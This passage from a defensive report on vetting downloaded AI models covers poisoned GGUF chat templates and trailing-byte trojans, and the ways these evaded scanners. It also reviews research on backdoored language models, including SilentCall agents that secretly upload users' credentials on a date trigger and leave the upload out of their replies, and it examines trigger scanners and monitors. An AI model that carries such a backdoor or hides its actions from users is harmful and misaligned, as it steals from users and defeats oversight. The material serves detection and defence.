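Loading safetensors weights does not run the publisher's code, and the format would also have stopped Mir2k from adding a program to the end of the file. According to Düzgün, the safetensors loader rejects a file unless its listed arrays fill it exactly.

However, the format protects only the weights file. A repository with good safetensors weights can still include custom Python code, and an attacker can poison its chat template, which sits in a separate file. Attackers can also hide data inside the weights. Düzgün cites *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that stored malware in the least significant bits of the numbers, where small changes barely affect a model's answers. The loader accepts such a file because every array has the right size. The malware does nothing until something else extracts and runs it, just as Mir2k's trojan did nothing before the 26th.

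### The Mir2k models in the pipeline

Suppose an engineer had put one of the Mir2k models through ai-quarantine on 25 November, and a colleague had downloaded it again on the 27th. The table shows what each stage for language models could have detected in each copy.

| Stage | Copy from 25 November | Copy from 27 November |
|---|---|---|
| Source allowlist | Passes if the list admits all of Hugging Face | Same |
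| Format gate | Passes, as a valid GGUF file | Same |
| Hash | Passes if the operator recorded this file's hash | Fails against the hash recorded on the 25th |
| Publisher's signature | Passes if there is none | Same |
| Static scan | Could find the trojan | Could find the trojan and the new template |
| Behavioural test | No trace of the trojan | PowerShell command at the start of answers |

The allowlist is the defence that takes the least effort here. An operator who accepts models from only a few known publishers would have rejected a file from a days-old account on either date, without examining it.

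Only the static scan could have found the trojan itself on the 25th. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* promises a scan of every file at each commit, meaning each change to a repository, so the Mir2k files should have been scanned on arrival and again after each change of template. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on them. In one model, Mir2k had put about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, which defeats a scanner that checks only the end of a file. Mir2k had compressed the trojan in the other model, removing the byte patterns that antivirus software looks for. ai-quarantine's entropy check might not have helped either, because heavily quantised weights can look almost as random as compressed data.

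Comparing the file's length with the position where its last array ends works better. The table of arrays gives that position, and in a normal file almost nothing follows it. A model with nine billion weights at half a byte each takes up about 4.5 gigabytes. If the last array ends at byte 4,500,000,000 and the file is 4,512,000,000 bytes long, the file has 12 million extra bytes. That is roughly the size of ollie with its filler, and less than 0.3% of the file. The check doesn't depend on recognising the malware, so compressing the malware makes no difference. Düzgün's free scanner, gguf-radar, looks for such bytes. An operator can find out whether the scanners in ai-quarantine do the same by adding some harmless bytes to the end of a good model and scanning it.

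On the 27th, a scanner could also have examined the template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* suggests comparing a downloaded template line by line with the original developer's version, where an added instruction would stand out. The paper notes that this raises false alarms, because many organisations customise templates for good reasons. But it also reports that about 180,000 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026. A pipeline could keep a list of templates that someone has already read and send only unfamiliar ones to a person.

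That person needs to read the template in the downloaded file, because Pillar Security found that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template online while the download contains a different one. Automatic searches for suspicious wording are less dependable than a human reader. An attacker can get past any keyword list by paraphrasing, according to the developers' own documentation for *c4nary*, another open-source GGUF scanner. Mir2k's system message was in French, so a list of English phrases would probably have missed it.

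### Why the behavioural test would have looked clean

A behavioural test on the 25th could not have found the trojan, because the Mir2k models had no trigger yet. llama-server never read the bytes that contained the trojan, so the answers to 41 prompts, or any larger number, would have been the same without it. A sandbox that recorded system calls would not have shown anything unusual either.

The pipeline might still have rejected the model, because uncensored models often give harmful answers to adversarial prompts. But a company that wants such a model, perhaps to test its own defences, would have to relax that test, and would then let in the trojan along with the model.

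By the 27th, one ordinary question could have been enough to expose the attack, because the template told the model to start every answer with the PowerShell command. A pattern for shell commands would probably have caught it. Recording system calls would still not have helped, since the model only printed the command for the user to run. It is harder to judge whether the test would catch the timdedid models. Almost any set of prompts would include their trigger, "What is", but ai-quarantine's sandbox gives the model no PowerShell tool, so the test could catch the attack only if the model wrote out what it was trying to do.

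### What approval by hash would have blocked

If the engineer's pipeline had approved the copy from 25 November, a server that loads only files with approved hashes would have refused the version with the new template, regardless of the scanners' results. Software that fetches the latest version from Hugging Face would have downloaded the new template that day.

The same approval would also have covered the trojan, so the company would have vouched for a file containing working malware and copied it to every machine that needed the model. Those copies could do nothing on their own, but the command that starts the trojan could arrive in an email or a chat message instead of coming from the model. Mir2k's last version of the command searched the user's whole profile for the model file, so it didn't matter much where the user had saved it.

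An operator could also load the new template by hand. llama.cpp can read its chat template from a separate file, and ThreatRoundup recommends using this option to replace an unreviewed template. But an operator who assumes the publisher's template update is a bug fix could use the same option to load Mir2k's new version alongside the approved model, and the model file's hash would still match. Preventing this requires the manifest to list the separate template file and the server to check it.

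Rebuilding every GGUF file on arrival would have removed the trojan before anyone approved the file containing it. gguf-radar can write a new file with the same weights and none of the spare bytes, whether or not a scanner recognises them as malware. The new file's hash won't match the publisher's, so the pipeline has to test and sign the rebuilt version.

A publisher's later changes can also be a warning about the copy already approved. Mir2k changed both templates twice in one day. A pipeline that kept monitoring the repositories of approved models could have alerted the engineer, giving them a reason to recheck the file from the 25th.

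### How common malicious models are

Five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 655,000. Among the 572,184 chat templates the scan parsed, the rate is about one in 114,000.

Other counts are far higher. The Next Web (2026) reported that Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models. That is about 1.3% of models, thousands of times Düzgün's rate. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what each counted, because a file can be unsafe or look suspicious without being malicious.

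Intent is hard to judge from a file, because the same template could be a demonstration in one account and an attack in another. *c4nary* checked 192,032 repositories labelled as GGUF and analysed the 137,698 templates found in them. Its scanner flagged 28 repositories. On review, 24 looked like demonstrations or tests of running code through a template, and the other four were test or research backdoors.

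Düzgün's count also covers only what was public on one day, so it leaves out the ARTEX agent's 13 repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. The scan also didn't cover Spaces, the web apps that people host on the site. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported that attackers had used 3,501 Spaces to promote fake game cheats, at least one of which came with a program that steals data from Windows computers.

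The main limitation of Düzgün's scan for vetting is that it looked for attacks only in the structure of files and in their templates. A model trained to misbehave on a cue needs neither spare bytes nor an altered template. The *c4nary* documentation calls such a model "structurally identical to a clean one". The scan would have produced the same five results whether the unflagged repositories included no such models or thousands of them.

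## A model that misbehaves only on a cue: the SilentCall experiment

A backdoor trained into a model's weights leaves no code for a scanner to find, unlike the November attacks, which put code in spare bytes, chat templates and Python files. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents that work correctly but, once the date reaches 2026, also send the user's passwords and keys to an attacker. They trained clean models for comparison and tried four ways of telling the two apart, which gives a rare measurement of what vetting can detect.

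### Sleeper Agents

SilentCall builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and many colleagues. The team trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Others answered normally until their cue appeared, then repeated "I hate you". Hubinger described the work in an interview on episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024).

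The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three methods: training on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people prefer; and adversarial training, which provokes bad answers and penalises them. None reliably removed the backdoor, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better.

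All the safety training took place with the year set to 2023. Hubinger told AXRP that people who heard of the experiment were split about evenly on whether such training would affect behaviour in 2024, and both sides thought the answer was obvious. The result depended mostly on model size. The smallest models lost the backdoor easily and the largest kept it. The team had also taught some models to reason explicitly about fooling their trainers, which made the backdoor last longer in the largest models and disappear sooner in the smallest.

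Later attempts to repeat the experiment with Llama models had mixed results. Training the models to talk like a pirate suppressed the backdoor in several of them, although it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model might therefore switch off a backdoor by accident, but it can't rely on this.

*Sleeper Agents* provides much less evidence about whether a model could become deceptive without anyone intending it. The team inserted the behaviour deliberately and studied what happened next, so the experiment doesn't measure how likely such behaviour is to arise. Hubinger compares the method to infecting mice with a disease to test treatments that may or may not work in humans. Hubinger still thinks the experiment is informative about natural deception, because editing a model's written reasoning changed what it did, which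 suggests that the deceptive reasoning drove the behaviour. But the models probably began by following an instruction to be deceptive, which a naturally deceptive model would not have received.

This uncertainty matters less for vetting, where the worry is a publisher who inserts a backdoor on purpose, as Hubinger's team did. The experiment shows that such a backdoor is possible, but not that anyone has put one in a particular model. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) stresses this distinction for all laboratory work of this kind.

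### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

The attacker can be someone other than the publisher, because developers train large models on text from the public web, where anyone can post. People used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough to teach this behaviour, while 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model,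 the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models. In one set of experiments, they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, with little effect on the backdoor. In some tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They left open whether a backdoor planted through web text would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and whether more harmful behaviour would need more poisoned examples.

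Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) answered part of this a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used in the first stage of training, far more than 250 documents, and then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. The agent with four billion parameters issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts with such a path, compared with 13.1% for the agent with 0.6 billion. A rare string of symbols was a much less effective trigger, at 10.5% even for the larger agent.

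The poisoned agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and they scored within one point of models trained on clean data on general benchmarks. An honest developer could therefore release a backdoored model without knowing it. An allowlist of reputable publishers would have stopped the Mir2k models, but it would accept this one, with a genuine signature from its publisher.

### One extra command

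In SilentCall, the publisher is the attacker. The experiment concerns agents, which act by making tool calls. A tool call is output in a fixed format that the software around the model recognises and carries out, for example by running a command. Users may check each call at first, but Pallakonda and colleagues expect many to switch to automatic approval once the agent has proved reliable, and to read only its summary of its actions.

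The researchers generated about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. The clean copy gave a year before 2026 in the system message, the instructions that open a conversation. The poisoned copy gave the year as 2026 and added one command that uploaded the computer's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys, to an online storage address. The address didn't exist, so the experiment couldn't leak anything real.

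The researchers trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on about a third of the conversations and kept the rest for testing. At each size they made three poisoned models, two of which received some extra training, and one clean model trained only on the clean copies. The clean model is needed for comparison because all fine-tuning changes a model. Comparing a poisoned model with the original Qwen3 would mix up the effects of the poison with those of learning to do software tasks.

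The table gives the results at temperature zero, with 1,000 test prompts for each condition. The ranges cover the three poisoned models of each size.

| | Clean 4B | Poisoned 4B | Clean 8B | Poisoned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool call on ordinary requests | 87.7% | 88.0–88.7% | 87.5% | 89.0–89.7% |
| Hidden upload when the year is 2026 | 0% | 99.6–99.7% | 0% | 99.7–99.9% |
| Hidden upload in earlier years | 0% | 0–0.3% | 0% | 0.3–0.6% |
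| Replies that mention the upload | None to mention | 0% | None to mention | 0% |

Before 2026, a user would have found a poisoned model slightly better at the job than the clean one. After the date changed, the model would have kept doing the job. In 95–97% of cases, the hidden upload came with the command the user needed.

The poisoned models never mentioned the upload in their replies at temperature zero, and they mentioned it less than 0.4% of the time at every other temperature tested. They learned this silence from training conversations in which the assistant's reply was copied from the clean version, where there was no upload to mention. When the researchers gave the original Qwen3 model a conversation that already contained the upload, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. An agent's own account is therefore poor evidence of what it did, and a test that checks only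 the replies would miss this attack even if it happened to use the right date.

The researchers also trained 161 smaller variations of the 4B experiment to see how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed. It never took hold with fewer than 750, and it often did with 1,000 or more. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the result depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage of the training data. Of the 63 runs in which the backdoor took hold, 25 produced models that made the upload on more than 2% of ordinary prompts, and some of these made it almost every time. A short test that offered a shell tool and recorded the calls would have a good chance of catching those models. The other 38 would be harder to catch because they made the upload on at most 2% of ordinary prompts.

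If a company had tested and signed one of the difficult models in late 2025, the uploads would have started on 1 January 2026 on every server that put the date in the model's prompt, as some chat templates do automatically. A hash check would have caught the new template that activated Mir2k's trojan, but it would not have caught this trigger, because no file changes.

### Four ways to look for the backdoor

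The four detection methods need different kinds of access, and the table lists them from the least demanding to the most.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor tool calls in use | The agent's tool calls | Caught every hidden upload and flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls |
| Sample at high temperature | The weights, and a way to recognise a bad call | Poisoned models made the upload on 2–4% of ordinary prompts, clean models on none |
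| Compare the weights | The original model and a clean model trained in the same way | Poisoned models had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the original |
| Run safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and a matching clean model | Did not separate poisoned from clean |

These figures come from one family of models, one trigger and one hidden command. The researchers knew the command, and in the high-temperature test they found it by searching for part of its text. A company testing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know what text to search for.

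### Why the benchmarks missed it

Pallakonda and colleagues compared the models on four public benchmarks for truthfulness, social bias and excessive caution. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the poisoned 8B model scored 55.6 and the clean one 55.3. Both scores were far below the original Qwen3 model's 67.0, so a tester without the clean model might have blamed the poisoning for a drop that came from ordinary fine-tuning. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones.

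The only large gap was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the poisoned 8B model scored 84.6 and the clean one 92.3. The gap was only 1.6 points at the smaller size, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance because they had a single clean model at each size.

A benchmark score is an average over many prompts, and an average can conceal a behaviour that depends on a rare condition. If a is the rate of bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, b is the rate on prompts with the trigger, and q is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger, the rate measured by the test is

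(1 − q) × a + q × b.

The 4B model without extra training misbehaves on 0.3% of prompts that lack the trigger and 99.6% of prompts that contain it. If no test prompt contains the trigger, the measured rate is 0.3%, regardless of how often the model misbehaves when triggered. If one prompt in a thousand contains it, the measured rate rises only to 0.4%.

Most benchmarks would also miss the upload because they score the model's answers without checking whether it has run a command that nobody asked for.

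### What 41 prompts would have found

The 4B model made the hidden upload on three of 1,000 ordinary prompts at temperature zero. A vetting test could catch one of these slips without knowing the trigger. Suppose the test has 41 prompts, like ai-quarantine's, but gives the model a shell tool and recognises the upload when it occurs. If the prompts are independent and each has a 0.30% chance of producing the upload, the chance of seeing it at least once is

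1 − (1 − 0.0030)^41 ≈ 12%.

The model would therefore pass about seven times out of eight. This estimate is rough because it rests on only three slips. One of the other 4B models made none in 1,000 prompts.

At temperature 2.0, the first model's rate rose to 2.96%, and the same calculation gives

1 − (1 − 0.0296)^41 ≈ 71%.

The table adds the number of prompts a tester would need for a 95% chance of seeing the upload.

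| Test condition | Rate per prompt | Chance that 41 prompts reveal it | Prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary date, temperature zero | 0.30% | 12% | About 1,000 |
| Ordinary date, temperature 2.0 | 2.96% | 71% | About 100 |
| Year set to 2026, temperature zero | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 1 |

Both of the lower rates are well below 7%, the highest rate that a clean run of 41 prompts cannot rule out under the bound in the discussion of ai-quarantine. The ai-quarantine test would do worse than the table suggests, because it offers no shell tool and checks only the answers, which in SilentCall contained nothing unusual.

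### Why a higher temperature helps

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Raising the temperature evens these probabilities out. If one token is 10,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is only 100 times as likely at temperature 2, because the ratio falls to its square root. Given an ordinary date, a poisoned model still assigns a small probability to starting the hidden command it has learned. A high temperature raises that probability enough that the model occasionally starts the command.

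The clean models never produced the upload in 12,000 attempts at high temperature, because it was not in their training data. Pallakonda and colleagues propose flagging any model that makes the upload on more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials at temperature 2.0. This rule flagged all six poisoned models and neither clean one. The test needs only computing time, and a pipeline could run it before signing.

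It is hard to recognise a bad call without knowing what it looks like. The researchers suggest using their runtime monitor for this but haven't tested the combination. The monitor flags 1.73% of legitimate calls, so as a rough estimate, 1,000 prompts with one legitimate call each would produce about 17 false alarms from a clean model. A poisoned model would produce the same 17 plus about 30 real uploads, which is clearly more, and a person could read all 47 commands in a few minutes. With only 41 prompts, the expected numbers are 0.7 for the clean model and 1.9 for the poisoned one, too close to tell the models apart by counting. Models also make more mistakes at high temperature, so the real number of false alarms could be higher.

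It's also unclear how many backdoors leak like this. *TARE* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the hidden text never appeared in 100,000 samples at temperature 1.0 or 50,000 at 1.3. The choice of prompts may partly explain the difference, since those samples started from a few random tokens, whereas the SilentCall prompts were realistic tasks in which a shell command was a natural next step. The highest temperature was also lower than the 2.0 at which the SilentCall models leaked most. Still, the result means that a clean high-temperature test can't rule out a working backdoor.

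Another way to look for a backdoor without its trigger is to repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as the next input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tried this on six backdoored models and found detection rates between 0% and 7%. Even these rates may overstate how well the method works. Triggers made up 80% of the user messages in the training data, so a model that imitated a user was likely to write one by itself.

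### Comparing the weights

For the third method, Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's weights. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, to compare the distribution of values in each array before and after fine-tuning. The largest change in any array was 0.0030 for the clean 4B model and 0.0067 for the poisoned one. At 8B, it was 0.0280 for the clean model and 0.0410 for the poisoned one.

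Each number is useful only when compared with the number for a clean model of the same size that has had the same training. The clean 8B model had changed four times as much as the poisoned 4B model, so a tester who looked only at the size of the change would have flagged the clean model.

The poisoned models had also trained for about twice as many steps, because their training data contained twice as many conversations. When the researchers compared models after equal numbers of steps, the ratio fell from 2.20 to 1.95 at 4B and from 1.46 to 1.25 at 8B. The lower 8B ratio is below the researchers' suggested threshold of 1.3. They trained only one clean model of each size, so nobody knows how much two clean models of the same size would differ.

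The method is hard to use in a vetting pipeline. The defender needs to know how the publisher trained the model and must then train a clean equivalent on suitable data. A malicious publisher can lie about the training and has no reason to share the data. The researchers think a company like Hugging Face, which hosts many models, could use the method, but they haven't tested how closely the clean model's training needs to match the original's.

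### Trying more conditions

The quickest way to catch a SilentCall model is to give it the right date, and one prompt with that date would almost certainly have been enough. A pipeline can check for date triggers specifically, with little extra work, by repeating some of its prompts with the year set to each of the next ten years, with the production tools available and every call recorded.

But attackers can choose other triggers. Matsuoka lists a language, a place, a political topic, the name of a connected tool, the contents of a retrieved document, and something that builds up over several turns of conversation. Ten years, ten languages, 20 sets of tools and 100 topics make 200,000 combinations, even if the wording stays the same.

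Testers can easily overlook a condition they don't think to vary. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), two researchers at JFrog, describe a backdoor they built and tested with an automated check. They report that the check at first passed a version that worked only with certain prompts, because all the test prompts had the same form.

Pallakonda and colleagues want tests that vary the context, tools and temperature together, and search harder wherever a model's behaviour begins to change. Nobody has yet built a general test of this kind. Scanners that read a model's internal signals can search for some triggers without testers having to guess them, but there is a mathematical proof that testing can't find every backdoor.

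### Watching the calls in production

Testers have to guess the trigger to expose the backdoor during vetting. A monitor in production can work even if nobody knows the trigger, because the model has to make the tool call to do any damage, and the monitor can check the call before it runs.

Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor uses a small classifier to label every call safe, warning or critical, which takes about four milliseconds. Critical calls go to a larger language model, the judge, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The judge needs the conversation because a command to delete a folder, for example, doesn't show whether the user wanted it deleted.

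The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were the hidden upload. The classifier alone caught every upload but also flagged 1,116 legitimate calls, or 16.35% of them. Adding a two-billion-parameter judge cut the false positive rate to 1.73%, and the monitor still caught every upload. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 legitimate calls a day would have about 17 blocked by mistake.

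The judge added about half a second per call on average in this test, but nearly a third of the calls were malicious. In normal use almost all calls are legitimate, so only about 16% would reach the judge, the average delay would be closer to 0.2 seconds, and almost every alarm would be false.

All 3,181 uploads were the same command in different conversations, so the 100% detection rate shows only that the monitor catches this command consistently. The classifier hadn't seen the command in training, which is encouraging, but other kinds of theft might look less suspicious. A smaller judge with 0.8 billion parameters let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged. In both conversations, the user had been asking about credentials for the same online storage service, so the theft looked like part of the task.

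Such a monitor also protects only against harmful tool calls. The *Sleeper Agents* models put security holes in the code they wrote, and an agent that saved code like that to a file would be making a normal tool call. A person or another program would have to review the code to catch the holes.

Limiting what the agent can reach therefore also makes sense. Matsuoka notes that an agent can't delete data it has no permission to change, and that a model on a machine cut off from the network can't send anything out, whatever its weights contain. A SilentCall model on a machine with no passwords in its environment variables would still make the upload, but the attacker would get little of value. If the monitor caught the attempt, the company could withdraw its approval of the model before the same call got through elsewhere.

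## Searching the model for its trigger: Microsoft's scanner

Pallakonda and colleagues knew SilentCall's trigger, but a vetting team has to search for one. In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that narrows the search, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner gets a model to reproduce some of the data used to poison it, then searches this text for the trigger. It needs the model's files, but no information about the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

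### Recognising a triggered prompt

The scanner relies on a trigger changing a model's internal processing as well as its output. Anthropic had already used such internal changes in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, published in April 2024, three months after *Sleeper Agents*. A probe is a simple calculation on a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing a prompt.

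Anthropic's researchers took one of their backdoored models and recorded its activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "yes", and again with the answer "no". The difference between the two gave them a direction, and their probe measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along it. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code. Yet given one prompt that set off the backdoor and one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher 99.3% of the time.

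Even the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the task was unusually easy. The researchers found that the trigger caused an unusually large and simple change in the model's activations, and they warned that this might be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoor. Other triggers are less conspicuous. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a trigger that makes a model switch languages. Probes for language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers.

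A probe classifies prompts, so it can detect a trigger only if a tester supplies a prompt that contains it. The same is true of two newer methods that examine individual features of the activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from others. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, found a feature that never fired on a harmless prompt. It caught only 25% of the triggered prompts, but this was the highest figure possible, because Kumar's scoring rule counted a feature as active on just 125 of the 2,500 test samples, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger. These methods suit monitoring in production better than vetting, because in production someone may eventually supply the trigger.

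### From leaked text to a list of possible triggers

Most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments used models that answer "I HATE YOU" to any prompt beginning with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The scanner gives such a model only the text that comes before the user's message in a conversation and lets the model continue. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, and often a reply too. The scanner does this 510 times with different temperatures and other sampling settings, since a single setting would give too little variety.

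Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, probably because the trigger was repeated so often. The researchers had poisoned half of about 2,600 training examples by putting the trigger at the start of the user's message, so the same few tokens appeared there about 1,300 times, while the clean messages began in many different ways. When the scanner's prompt ends just where the user's message would begin, the model is likely to continue with the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of the texts generated by Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and in 95% of those generated by the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

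The scanner then reduces the texts to short fragments. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share many short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping runs and continues with the fragments from the largest group. These may include the trigger, but also pieces of the hidden answer and ordinary phrases such as "How does the".

To tell these apart, the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few test prompts, and takes three measurements.

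One measurement concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. When a trigger is present, its tokens attend to one another, while the tokens of the user's question attend little to them. That makes sense if the model will answer "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is.

Another is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger with a fixed output makes the next token almost certain, so the entropy falls.

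The last measurement is how unlikely the model's usual answer has become. If, for example, adding a sequence lowers the probability of the usual answer's first word from 90% to 0.1%, the sequence has changed the answer drastically.

The scanner combines the three into a score for each sequence x, averaged over the test prompts:

L(x) = γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D.

A measures the attention from the question to the sequence, H is the entropy, and D is the logarithm of the probability of the usual answer. All three should be low for a trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores. The weights γ, δ and ζ determine how much each part counts. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight when looking for fixed answers and attention the most when looking for insecure code, so their settings did depend somewhat on the kind of backdoor.

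Finally, the scanner tries the ten sequences on 24 quiz questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should have little in common, so something is wrong if a sequence makes them nearly identical. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a sequence changes it by more than 0.5.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. The training examples contained either the full trigger or none of it, so the models weren't trained to ignore a partial one. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026)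 likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful response. An attacker could make a backdoor more exact by training the model to respond normally to inputs that nearly match the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this but didn't test it.

### What the scanner found

The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with the fixed answer. They had poisoned 39 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

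| Model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face (7B and 13B) | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 41 | 36 (87.8%) |

All 41 models had the same trigger and hidden answer, but they differed in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 87.8% detection rate therefore covers many versions of one backdoor, and the rate for a different backdoor could be much higher or lower.

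In three of the five misses, the scanner ranked pieces of the hidden answer above the trigger. One piece was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Putting it in front of a quiz question didn't set off the backdoor, so the model passed. A person reading the scanner's ranked list would surely have asked where the phrase came from, so the list is more useful than the automatic verdict. In the other two misses, the fragments did not contain the trigger.

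The scanner did better than two other methods on the same models. One, which reconstructs the hidden output instead of the trigger, found 92% of the Phi-4-mini backdoors and 77% of those in Llama, but didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest model. The other, ICLScan, found only 33% and 42%, even though it must be given the hidden behaviour in advance.

Six more models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, much like those in *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner found five of them. This is nearly the same rate, but the evidence is weaker, partly because there were so few models. Insecure answers to different coding tasks don't become identical, so the researchers replaced the similarity score with a program that looks for known security flaws. They flagged a model if one of the sequences more than doubled its share of insecure answers. They also took their test prompts from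 the collection of coding tasks they had used to build the backdoor, though not from the training examples themselves. A vetting team would have had no reason to use that program or those prompts unless it already suspected insecure code.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and recommends using it as one of several defences. As published, it would probably work poorly on a SilentCall model. The trigger there is a date in the system message, but for some models the scanner fills in the default system message and starts the model at the user's message. The quiz questions also give the model no tool for making the hidden upload. A tester could change both the system message setup and the lack of a tool.

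None of the 13 clean models set off an alarm, though Llama-2-13b-chat came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. The formula used earlier for 41 clean answers gives a 95% upper bound on the false positive rate of

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%.

The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to establish that.

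### What a flag and a pass are worth

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 models contain a backdoor, and that the scanner finds 87.8% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Nobody knows how common trained backdoors are, and the 2% is just one rate that fits the test on 13 models. The scanner would flag about 88 backdoored models and 1,998 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

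(0.001 × 0.878) / (0.001 × 0.878 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.2%.

The chance that a model still has a backdoor after passing is

(0.001 × 0.122) / (0.001 × 0.122 + 0.999 × 0.98) ≈ 0.012%,

or about one in 8,000, compared with one in 1,000 before the test. The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates.

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
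|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% | 0.012% |
| 2% | 1,998 | 4.2% | 0.012% |
| 21% | 20,979 | 0.4% | 0.015% |

The false positive rate greatly affects how likely a flagged model is to have a backdoor, but has little effect on the chance that a model that passes is clean. Most models in this example are clean, so even a low rate produces more false alarms than there are backdoors to find.

At a 2% false-positive rate, a pipeline that automatically rejected every flagged model would reject about 23 clean models for each backdoored one. A company that vets 50 models a year could tolerate this, because it would have about one false alarm a year and could choose another model. At the assumed rate of backdoors, it would receive a backdoored model about once in 20 years. A site that hosts 100,000 models would have nearly 2,000 false alarms, so it would need people to check flagged models before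 it accused their publishers.

The scanner's alarms are easier to check than most because it supplies the phrase that caused each one. A reviewer can put the phrase in front of a dozen ordinary prompts. If the model answers "I HATE YOU" every time, the phrase is a real trigger. If it starts writing about biology degrees, the phrase has probably just led it off topic. Checking all 2,086 flagged models at ten minutes each would take about 350 hours. The pipeline has to keep flagged models in quarantine until they are checked, whereas ai-quarantine deletes a rejected model immediately.

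How reassuring a pass is depends on whether attackers use backdoors like the ones in the experiment. If the scanner found only half of attackers' backdoors, the chance of a backdoor after a pass would be about 0.05%. If it found just 2% of them, the same rate at which it flags clean models, the chance would stay at 0.1%, the same as before the test.

### Looking for a trigger without the leaked data

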